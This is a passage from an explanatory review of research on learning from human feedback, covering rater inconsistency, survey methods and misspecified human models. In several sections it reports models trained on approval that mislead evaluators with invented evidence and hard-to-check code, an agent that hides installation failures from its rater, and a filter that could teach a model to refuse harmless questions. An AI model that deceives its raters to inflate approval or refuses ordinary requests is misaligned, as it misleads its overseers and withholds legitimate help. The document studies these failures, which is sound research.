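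Despite these results, a system can benefit from going beyond what people literally say. In Sumers and colleagues' 2020 study, a program that drew extra conclusions from teachers' messages came close to the performance of human learners, and did better than one that used only the messages' explicit content. Their 2022 paper suggests reducing the risk by inferring what the speaker is trying to do as well as what the speaker wants. A system would then give less weight to the guide's remark about green mushrooms if the guide might have been talking only about the mushroom in front of them.

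### People who know they are training an AI

The participants in these studies knew they were teaching. Many systems also learn from ordinary behaviour, such as what people buy or which offers they accept, on the assumption that people would have behaved the same way if nobody had been collecting the data.

Treiman, Ho and Kool tested this assumption with the ultimatum game. (This is Chien-Ju Ho, not Mark Ho, who led the dog-training experiments.) One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A player who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero.

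*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023) found that people gave up money to teach an AI to be fair. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), by the same team, reported five further experiments in which people again changed their decisions when they knew that an AI would learn from them. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a summary from the team's university, WashU.

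The change also lasted beyond the first session, which took only about five minutes. Kool told Government Technology, a news outlet, that participants who returned two or three days later played as they had before, even though the researchers had told them they were no longer training an AI. This lasting effect is a strong reason to give each condition its own group of participants.

It isn't obvious which behaviour a system should learn from. The choices people make while training an AI are misleading if the aim is to predict which offers people will accept. But they may be the better guide if the aim is an AI that makes offers people consider fair, because they show what people want from the AI and what they would pay to get it. Treiman also pointed out that fairness has a clear definition in this game but not in many other situations, where people might teach an AI conflicting lessons.

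*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), a later paper by the same team, describes three experiments on whether people change their choices intuitively, following social norms, or deliberately, to gain more for themselves. All three papers use the ultimatum game, so a replication by another team with a different task would make the evidence much stronger. The research on teaching has a similar weakness, because Mark Ho co-wrote all the studies of dog training and of teaching in words described here, and Milli and Dragan used data from one of his experiments.

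## Tests of whether ratings express stable and informed judgements

The people who trained virtual dogs knew what they wanted the dog to do and could see whether it had done it. Someone rating a chatbot's reply to a political question, or its summary of a document they haven't read, may lack one or both of these advantages. Researchers have tested for each separately, by checking whether raters give the same answer when a question is repeated, and whether their judgements are right when they can be verified.

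### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers call an answer a non-attitude when the person giving it has no opinion on the question. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, the first answer hardly predicted the second. Later researchers found that the spread of answers changes a lot when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option. A learner cannot distinguish non-attitudes from real opinions. If raters without an opinion split evenly between two responses, a learner that uses the Boltzmann model will estimate that the responses are equally good.

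A person with a constructed preference has reasons for the answer but assembles them on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One sign is that people sometimes choose A over B but give B the higher number when asked to put a number on each. Another is that people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% death rate.

Constructed preferences can still be useful. If a rater chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is a weak preference and that training on it can be defensible. But the data can mislead if they cover only some of the contexts. Suppose people choose A 90% of the time with one wording and 60% with another. With β = 1, the average of 75% implies that A's reward is 1.1 higher than B's. Data from only the first wording would give a difference of 2.2, and collecting more answers with that wording would reduce the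 uncertainty around this estimate without correcting it.

Ghafouri and colleagues are concerned with judgements about harm, political neutrality or emotional support, where developers most want to know what people value and where people are least likely to have made up their minds. They don't claim that all feedback is unstable. When one response is clearly better, most raters probably have a stable preference.

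### Four checks on a rater's consistency

Their remedy is to ask equivalent questions more than once. They describe four checks:

| Check | What differs between the questions | What inconsistent answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Only the time | No opinion |
| Framing | The wording | A constructed preference |
| Order | Which response comes first | Carelessness or anchoring |
| Cross-item | The example, but not the value at stake | No settled position |

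None of these checks detects raters who understand the question differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can still pass every check.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first two checks to existing data by searching for questions that the same person had answered twice. They used PRISM's scores for chatbot responses and PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. A program identified pairs of prompts with similar meanings, and the team counted a pair as inconsistent if the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms.

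The PRISM count overstates how inconsistent the ratings were, because only 65 of the 136 pairs had the same response as well as the same prompt, and a rater can consistently give different scores to different responses. In 44 of those 65, the responses also came from the same language model. In the most striking case, a rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

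The team sorted the 44 cases by hand. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, like the greeting, and 14 to be constructed preferences. In one of these 14, a rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem either balanced or evasive. Four more cases looked like mistakes. In one, a rater gave 47 to a reply that only repeated the question, but gave the same reply 1 another time. The last case looked like a real opinion that hadn't settled.

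The team had already selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the proportions don't mean that 57% of all ratings are non-attitudes. The sorting also depended on whether the team thought anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, so their finding that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude is close to true by definition. The inconsistent ratings of the greeting might also come from unstable use of the scale rather than a missing preference. Someone could reliably prefer a friendly greeting to a rude one without knowing what number to give it.

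PluriHarms examined whether people's ratings changed when a prompt was reworded. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words, and 47 of the 281 pairs of ratings (16.7%) differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help with disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. The test used only three pairs of prompts, and whether two prompts are equivalent is itself a judgement, but a 100-point difference between the two reactor prompts is hard to justify however they are interpreted.

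### Does filtering remove noise or people?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters in PluriHarms changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases and moved mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100.

Their appendix supports smaller effects. The 13 points is the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. If both halves gave the same number of ratings, dropping either half would move the mean by about 6.6 points. For the verdicts, the team repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority view. Compared with draws from all raters, draws from only the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and draws from only the less consistent half changed it for 11. If the analysis covered all 150 prompts in PluriHarms, 17 is about 11% and the two counts together, 28, are 18.7%, so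 the headline figure may be their sum.

Whether the filter removes noise depends on how it measures inconsistency. For this analysis, the team grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, rather than using repeated questions. They calculated the variance of each person's ratings within a theme and divided it by the variance they would expect from a random selection of that person's ratings. A ratio far below 1 means that the person rates the prompts in a theme similarly.

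That isn't the same as being reliable. Consider five invented prompts about weapons, ranging from a request for bomb-making instructions to a question about swords in a museum:

| | Ratings | Mean | Variance | Ratio, if the expected variance is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 100, 95, 95, 95, 90 | 95 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Rater 2 | 100, 90, 80, 20, 10 | 60 | 1,400 | 1.4 |

Rater 2 counts as highly inconsistent but might give the same five ratings next month. The filter would remove this rater, who distinguishes questions about bombs from questions about museum swords, and keep the one who finds the whole subject alarming. A system trained on the remaining ratings could learn to refuse to answer the question about museum swords.

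This may partly explain why the less consistent raters in PluriHarms also rated prompts as less harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues take that difference as evidence against ordinary noise, which they expect to be symmetric. However, noise on a scale with limits needn't be symmetric. Random answers between 0 and 100 average 50, so a rater whose honest ratings for a set of prompts average 80, but who answers at random a quarter of the time, will average 72.5. The results therefore fit careless raters and discriminating ones about equally well, and a filter should remove only the careless ones.

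The team also found that, among 97 people in PluriHarms, race, gender, age, education, politics and religion explained very little of raters' inconsistency. This is some evidence that the filter wouldn't exclude a demographic group, but it could still exclude a point of view. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### A retest to separate noise from disagreement

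Asking the same people the same questions again would settle much of this. Suppose 60% of the answers to a question favour response A. That could happen because 60% of raters firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, or because every rater is wavering and picks A six times in ten. One answer per person cannot distinguish the two. Nor can the rate at which different raters agree, which is 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% either way. The difference appears only when people repeat the question:

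| Raters | Two different raters agree | A rater repeats their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% always choose A, 40% always choose B | 52% | 100% |
| Everyone chooses A 60% of the time | 52% | 52% |
| A mixture of the two | 52% | 76% |

The calculation is simple. Let p be a rater's own probability of choosing A. If repeated answers are independent, then

agreement with oneself − agreement with others = 2 × variance of p across raters

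In the last row, the difference is 24 percentage points, so the variance of p is 0.12. The total variance of a single answer is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Half of the variation therefore comes from lasting differences between people, and half from inconsistency in each person's answers.

If the raters are firmly divided, no single reward can satisfy both groups, and collecting more answers will only give a more exact estimate of each group's size. If they are wavering, averaging more answers will at least give a reliable estimate of a weak preference.

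Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's questions, in a later session if possible and otherwise after at least 20 other questions. For 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person to estimate an individual's consistency. That many repeats is enough to spot someone who answers at random, but not to rank the other raters, because with 20 repeats an estimate of 80% consistency could easily be wrong by 18 points in either direction.

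For more thorough work, they suggest repeating 20% to 30% of the questions after one or two weeks. People who remember their earlier answers would look more consistent than they are. A long gap makes remembering harder, but it also gives people time to change their minds. The instructions have to stay the same in both sessions, since people answer differently when they think they are training an AI. Swapping the order of the responses in only half of the repeats would also help distinguish the effect of order from a change of mind.

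Small retests suggest that people often change their choice when they compare the same chatbot responses again. In the retest for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants chose the same response again in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons. We would see the same rate if everyone had a favoured response and picked it 80% of the time each time they were asked. Even when people had originally found one response much better, they chose it again 73.9% of the time.

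Other judgements are steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then re-rated some pairs with the order reversed. No repeated rating moved by more than one point. Yet agreement between people about overall similarity was only 0.373 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that each rater had a steady idea of what makes two texts similar, and that these ideas differed between raters. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which introduces a statistical method for dividing up the variation in labels, similarly found in its case study that most disagreement came from stable differences between raters rather than from items that everyone found ambiguous.

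Hiring more raters doesn't show whether they disagree because their judgements are unstable or because they are firmly divided. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compares preferences about text and audio, estimates that each spoken response needs three or four raters for moderately reliable ratings, and that good reliability costs nine times as much as using one rater. Adding raters makes the average more dependable, but if listeners are firmly divided, the average may not represent any listener's judgement.

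### Collecting preferences as a survey

Retests are routine in survey research, and several researchers want developers to borrow more of its methods. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, point out that few machine-learning researchers are trained in data collection. *AAPOR short course 2026*, a set of teaching slides, matches kinds of survey error to labelling tasks. For example, an interviewer who influences the answers corresponds to a rater who influences the labels, and a survey that misses part of the population corresponds to a project that never hires certain raters.

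D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, go further and argue that training on human feedback is already partly a survey, and a poor one. They fault current practice on whether the questions measure what developers intend, whom the raters are supposed to represent, and how developers combine and interpret the answers. Their evidence comes from a critical reading of OpenAI's public reports, system cards and product documents since 2017, so it is limited to what one company has chosen to disclose, and they consider those disclosures insufficient.

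They also argue that feedback collection resembles content moderation, because it determines what a system may do. Developers tell raters in advance what counts as good behaviour, then filter out or merge the remaining disagreements. This complicates the consistency checks. If the guidelines tell raters to mark down any reply that gives medical advice, a diligent rater will do so whatever the wording or order, and will pass all four checks. These stable ratings would express the preference of whoever wrote the guidelines.

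A developer may reasonably want ratings that reflect its policy rather than raters' personal opinions of that policy, but describing the result as what people prefer would be misleading. Opinion surveys usually try to keep the interviewer's views out of the answers, so the comparison with surveys fits best when developers want to know what the public thinks.

### Convincing answers and correct ones

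A rater with firm opinions can still choose the worse response because its faults are hard to see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied whether training on approval makes this more likely. They chose two tasks with checkable answers. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed a full set of tests, 34 on average.

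Wen and colleagues then trained the models by reinforcement learning to win approval. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare responses from two chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. A pilot study had shown that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests of their own.

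For the reading task, they recruited 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Each had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it. The evaluators saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct judgements.

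| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely improved. Correctness fell by 1.8 points with the Chatbot Arena rewards, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment. Evaluators did worse than chance after the system was trained with the first reward model.

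The evaluators still made an effort after the model was trained. In the reading task they used the full three minutes both before and after training, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Nine of the ten programmers and more than 70% of the readers became less accurate, so a few gullible people don't account for the increase in errors.

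The trained models' mistakes were harder to catch. In the reading task, the original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other, while the trained model argued consistently for the wrong answer and supported it with plausible invented evidence. In the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own simple tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its mistake was easy to find.

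### The dispute over the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original paper's code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of its result. They think the bugs made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.

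Chandna and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is partial, but argue that the bugs alone are enough to put the conclusions in doubt. They also object that standard training optimises feedback from annotators, which differs from feedback from users, so the experiment reveals little about how often ordinary training produces misleading models.

After this critique, the experiment is weak evidence that standard training makes models more misleading. But the dispute is about the reinforcement learning, so the finding that evaluators were wrong about 31% to 43% of outputs from models that hadn't gone through it probably survives. The evaluators were experienced and had a financial reason to be right. Their time limits were strict, and Wen and colleagues didn't vary them, so we don't know how much better people would have done with an hour. But many raters, including Christiano and colleagues'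 contractors, work much faster than these limits required.

The evaluators took part only after training, so their mistakes didn't cause it to go wrong. The people whose judgements trained the first reward model had worked without a time limit. A direct test of the effect of uninformed raters would be to train one model on hurried judgements and another on careful ones, then compare how often each model was correct.

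### A rater who sees only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues modelled this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). Their rater follows the Boltzmann model but sees only part of each segment and has to guess the rest. The formula therefore replaces the true reward with the reward the rater expects based on what they saw.

Suppose an agent installs software for a user who rates the work after seeing only the log. A working installation is worth 4 points, a failed one is worth 0, and half of all attempts fail. The agent can show error messages in the log or hide them. Hiding a failure takes 1 point off the value to the user because the fault is then harder to find. The user believes that a clean log means a 90% chance of success, so a clean log has an expected reward of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

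Now the rater compares two failed attempts, one with a visible error and one with a hidden error. Their true rewards are 0 and −1, but the rater sees a certain failure and a probable success. With β = 1, the rater chooses the hidden failure 97% of the time. A learner that assumes raters see everything will then favour the wrong policy:

| Average per attempt | Errors visible | Errors hidden |
|---|---|---|
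| True reward | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Reward as the rater judges it | 1.8 | 3.6 |

Even if the rater knows that the agent hides every failure, they choose a hidden failure over a visible one 82% of the time. A clean log then indicates only a 50% chance of success, but its expected reward of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5 is still higher than the reward for a visible failure.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the policy earns approval by making the rater overestimate its performance. They also define overjustification, in which a policy gives up some true reward to make a better impression, for example by spending time on a detailed report that the owner doesn't need. They proved that, under certain conditions, training that ignores the rater's limited view produces one or both. If the designers know what the rater sees and believes, they can sometimes work out the true rewards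 from the rater's choices, but other times the choices fit several sets of rewards. These results concern a modelled rater whose beliefs the designers can write down, and real people's beliefs about an agent are much harder to establish.

A scripted rater that reads the true reward would never reveal the problem. It would choose the visible failure over the hidden one 73% of the time, which would teach the agent not to hide errors. A clean log cannot mislead it, because it doesn't use the log. It also cannot have a non-attitude, because it can look up a reward even for a greeting.

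Wen and colleagues also checked what happened when they rewarded their models for true correctness, as a perfect scripted rater would. The models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. Someone who tested the method only this way would have found nothing wrong.

A script can reveal the problem if its designers limit the information it uses. The two-test reward for programs, which was limited in this way, had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' judgements, compared with 0.63 between one evaluator and another. Passing two easy tests predicted the evaluators' judgements better than true correctness did, which had a correlation of only 0.49. However, Wen and colleagues could design this reward only because they had first watched people check programs.

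### Studying the judges first

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued that if developers plan to train systems on human judgement, researchers should begin testing how well people judge before those systems exist. Their main example was debate, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which is right. Researchers could test the method without training any AI by having two experts argue and a non-expert judge. If the judge often picked the wrong side, researchers would know the method had a problem and could look for better rules or better ways to train judges.

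*What Users Cannot See* (2026) suggests that expertise greatly affects how much judges of chatbot responses agree. Experts and lay people rated how far responses to people seeking emotional support soothed, reframed or endorsed. Agreement between experts was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement between lay people ranged from 0.08 to 0.27. The study used different statistics for the two groups, and the estimates for experts are imprecise, so the exact gap is uncertain. Experts may also agree because they learned the same definitions, which wouldn't make them better judges of what comforts a particular person.

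Researchers may be able to recognise uncertain judgements from how raters read, without asking the question twice. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read two responses before choosing between them. People who agreed with other raters were more likely to have reread the text, while those who went back and forth between the responses at least twice were more likely to disagree with others. Going back and forth could be a sign that a rater is forming a preference on the spot or cannot find the difference that matters, although some people may do it because they are careful. Repeating those comparisons a week later would show which raters' choices were stable, and checking the choices against known answers would show whether they were correct.

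## What a wrong human model costs and how it can be repaired

People differ from the usual human model in so many ways that testing every difference with participants would cost too much. Some differences are also harmless, because a system can learn the wrong numbers and still behave as people wanted.

### Errors that leave the policy unchanged

Suppose the people rating a chat assistant value a correct answer at 2 points and a friendly tone at 1, so they prefer a curt correct answer to a friendly wrong one. The learner estimates the two values from pairs of responses that differ in only one quality, and it has to assume a β for each quality.

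| Raters' β (correctness, tone) | β the learner assumes | Learned values | Response the assistant prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | Correct and curt |
| 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.25 | Correct and curt |
| 0.25, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1 | Wrong and friendly |
| 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 0.25 | 0.5, 1 | Wrong and friendly |

If raters are equally inconsistent about both qualities, the learned values shrink by the same factor and the assistant still prefers the right response. If they are inconsistent only about correctness, perhaps because facts are hard to check, the assistant prefers the wrong one. In the last row, the raters are inconsistent about both qualities, but the designers have found the right β for tone and not for correctness. Although their human model is more accurate than in the second row, the assistant is worse.

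Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors are harmless in general. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from a person's behaviour. One of their standards for a usable result is that the learned reward ranks all possible policies in the same order as the true one. They proved that two reward functions do this only if they differ by some combination of these changes:

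- multiplying every reward by the same positive number
- adding points for progress towards a state and taking the same points back for moving away from it, with an adjustment for discounting
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of a chance event without changing the average.

A wrong human model is harmless by this standard if people behave exactly as it would predict for one of these equivalent rewards. A wrong β is harmless if it is the same for every choice, because changing β then has the same effect as rescaling the rewards.

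This analysis assumes unlimited data and a policy that depends only on the learned reward. But companies usually penalise a language model during training for moving too far from its starting point. If the learned rewards are four times too small, that penalty is four times as large relative to them, so even a uniform error in β can change the result.

### How large the damage can be

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct human model guarantees a nearly correct reward. They first showed that it does not when the system learns from demonstrations, meaning that it watches what a person does. For any task with a continuous range of actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, they could construct a person who differs from the model by as little as they liked but whose true reward is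 very far from the learned one.

Their example is a person who picks a number between 0 and 1. A hidden parameter, also between 0 and 1, sets which end of the range the person likes. The learner sees one choice, say 0.9, and infers that the person likes high numbers. Suppose, however, that people with a parameter below 0.001, who like low numbers, are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny window around 0.9. If the window is narrow enough, the model is still almost perfect on average, but the learner's inference from this choice is completely wrong.

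A real person is unlikely to have a quirk at exactly the points where the learner happens to look. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for conditions that rule such cases out. The main one, strong log-concavity, roughly means that choices respond smoothly and in one direction to changes in reward. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Under this condition, and if the data point to a single best reward function,

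average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D is the average difference between the person's behaviour and the model's prediction (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving D halves the upper bound on the squared error.

Proportional growth can still be steep. Hong and colleagues also derived an upper limit on D for a person who is more short-sighted than the model assumes. With five possible actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount of 0.99 and a true discount of 0.9, the limit is 900. For comparison, D is only 1.6 when a person always takes the same action and the model assigns equal probability to all five. The guarantee is therefore almost uninformative here, although the actual error may be small.

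Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging, because smaller errors in the human model went with smaller errors in the inferred reward. This held in simulated mazes and in Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The learner had to infer the pad's position from the imitator's flying. People often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, which would mislead a learner that modelled them as experts. When the researchers mixed the expert model with the imitator in varying proportions, the error in the pad's inferred position fell as the imitator's share rose.

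This was an easy test because the imitator also simulated the person, so every change to the model moved it directly towards the right answer. Real improvements tend to fix one bias and leave others. Hong and colleagues write that refining the human model will steadily improve the learned reward, but they prove only that the upper bound on the error falls, and the error itself can rise or fall below that bound.

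Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring the error as a squared distance. Doubling every reward creates a large distance but leaves the best policy unchanged, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together but lead to opposite behaviour. For example, when the chat assistant's designers correct β for tone alone, the squared distance from the true values falls from 2.8 to 2.25, even though the assistant starts to prefer wrong answers.

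Skalse and Abate used a distance that is zero only when two rewards rank all policies identically, and concluded that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. They also point out that most real problems have more than one best-fitting reward, and that Hong and colleagues did not show whether log-concavity usually holds. The objection to squared distance is weaker for the Lunar Lander test, where the unknown was a position and being close to it is useful. But neither team showed that people who give feedback meet the conditions for the reassuring result.

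### Choosing which assumptions to test

Human studies should first test the assumptions whose failure would change the policy. Researchers can look for these before recruiting anyone by giving a scripted rater the suspected flaw, as in B-Pref, and increasing it in steps to find the level at which the policy changes.

The chat assistant reaches that point, and starts to prefer friendly wrong answers, when the raters' β for correctness is less than half their β for tone. A study with people then only has to establish which side of this threshold they are on, which usually takes fewer answers than measuring both values precisely. If they are far from the threshold, a more realistic model of their consistency would not change this choice.

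*Human irrationality* (2021) reports a similar exercise with simulated people with various biases. The learner either modelled the correct type of bias or always assumed the Boltzmann model with β = 10. The wrong assumption did much more harm than the differences between the biases. In one maze, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away. A Boltzmann learner infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the larger one, while a learner that models the short-sightedness does not.

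Assumptions about which options a person had also deserve early attention. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues which found that mistakes about these options can be catastrophic. The risk is greater with demonstrations than with comparisons, because a rater comparing two clips sees both, while a driver demonstrating a route may take the long way because they don't know a shorter road exists.

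Scripted tests miss any flaw that nobody thought to include, so researchers still need some open-ended observation of people, such as Wen and colleagues' pilot study of how people check programs.

### Changing the human model

When a study finds a harmful mismatch, the obvious repair is a better model of people. The most ambitious version is to learn their biases from data along with their goals. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), using simulated demonstrations from several similar tasks. Hong and colleagues summarise the paper as concluding that such learning is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. That fits the identification problem, since behaviour alone is not enough to tell a bias from a goal.

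A more modest repair keeps the Boltzmann model but fits β separately for each type of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues proposed this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2023) and tested it in simulation and in a user study. The benefit is clearest when a system combines several types of feedback. Someone who steers a robot clumsily with a joystick may still be good at choosing between two recordings. If the learner uses one β for both, it will treat the joystick movements as being as reliable as the choices. The method still needs a calibration task with a known reward, and the β fitted on that task may be wrong for harder questions of the same type.

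Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, go further and vary β for every answer. They want to counter cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. In a well-known example, people read about Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

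In their method, a language model reads the question, the responses and the person's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a bias. The learner then uses

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ (theta) is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. Suppose k is 10 and θ is 0.5. A choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. If three raters make the biased choice and one doesn't, the three together initially pull the learned reward about 0.05 in one direction, and the fourth pulls it 0.98 in the other, so the minority wins.

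Because β depends on which response the person chose, the probabilities of the two possible choices no longer add up to 100%. The method is therefore more a way of weighting answers than a model of how people choose. Its advantage over lowering β for every answer to a tricky question is that someone who avoids the trap keeps their full influence.

Horter and colleagues tested the method without human raters, by taking multiple-choice questions designed to trigger biases and labelling the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. On the larger of two datasets, with 2,900 test questions, a language model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training on these labels. Training with a fixed β of 1 reduced that to about 2%, while the varying β raised it to 67.6%. Fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better than 1, as we would expect if a shared β mainly rescales the rewards.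 On the smaller dataset, the varying β again did far better than fixed values, but its improvement over the original model was not significant with only 21 test questions.

The repair depends on how well the language model detects bias. For the 21 types of bias that it recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For four types where it did little better than guessing, the gain was at most one percentage point. The team also used questions with known answers to choose k and θ, and to correct the judge when it consistently pointed the wrong way, but questions of taste have no such answers.

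Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism when a language model overrules what people say. They argue that their method intervenes only where psychologists have documented irrational choices. But the language model identifies those choices, and it could mistake an unusual preference for an error. A study could check this by asking raters to choose quickly, then showing them the possible bias and letting them reconsider. If the adjusted rewards predicted their considered choices better than the unadjusted rewards did, the method would be recovering preferences the raters endorse.

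Another option is to assume less about people and accept learning less from them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a film-goer trying different genres. It first assumes only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero. A system can then do almost as well as the person by copying their latest choice, but it cannot reliably learn the full reward. Someone who settles on thrillers shows that they like thrillers best, but not whether they find comedies nearly as good or unbearable.

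If the person's choices instead settle into the Boltzmann pattern, simple counts can also reveal the values, because the person still picks a comedy now and then. These results are mathematical and involved no participants. They suggest asking what the system needs to know before building an elaborate human model, since a recommender that only has to find a favourite can rely on a weaker assumption than one that has to balance several goals.

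### Changing the question or the instructions

Designers can ask people to answer in the way the model assumes, instead of fitting the model to people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with the delivery game that Knox and colleagues had used, and again taught participants the point values first. They guided some groups to judge clips by summed reward and others to judge them by regret, and gave control groups neither kind of guidance.

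The researchers tested three kinds of guidance. The first showed people each clip's summed reward or regret, without telling them to use the number. The second trained people to calculate one of these quantities and choose by it, with feedback on practice pairs. The third changed only the wording of the question. Control participants read "Which path do you prefer?", while the others read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for summed reward) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

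The table shows how often people chose the clip that the intended model ranks higher, first in the control group and then in the guided group.

| Guidance | People per group | Summed reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number displayed | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
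| Reworded question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the number had a large effect, but the method is only a proof of concept, because an interface can't display a reward that nobody has written down. About a quarter of people's choices still went against the number, so they weren't following it blindly.

Training can work without a known reward for the final task, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of training. After training, the summed-reward group answered "which path has the highest score so far?", while the control group said which path they preferred. The trained group was reporting a calculated score, so the new question may account for much of the change.

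To see whether training carries over, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people on the van game and then tested them on a spaceship game with different point values. Training in summed reward carried over, but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect mental fatigue was the reason. On a scale from 1 to 7, the regret group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for the summed-reward group. They also rated their ability to judge the quantity lower, at 4.6 compared with 6.0. However, a difficulty rating of 2.4 is close to "very easy". Training in regret may instead have had little room to improve agreement, since the control group already agreed with regret 72.9% of the time and training had raised this to only 75.4% in the original game.

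Rewording the question had a significant effect only for summed reward. For regret, the average prediction penalty improved slightly and agreement fell slightly, but neither change was significant. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the van to a random place, a question meant to make people judge outcomes, including luck, significantly shifted their answers towards regret instead. Designers therefore can't assume from its wording alone that a question will work as intended.

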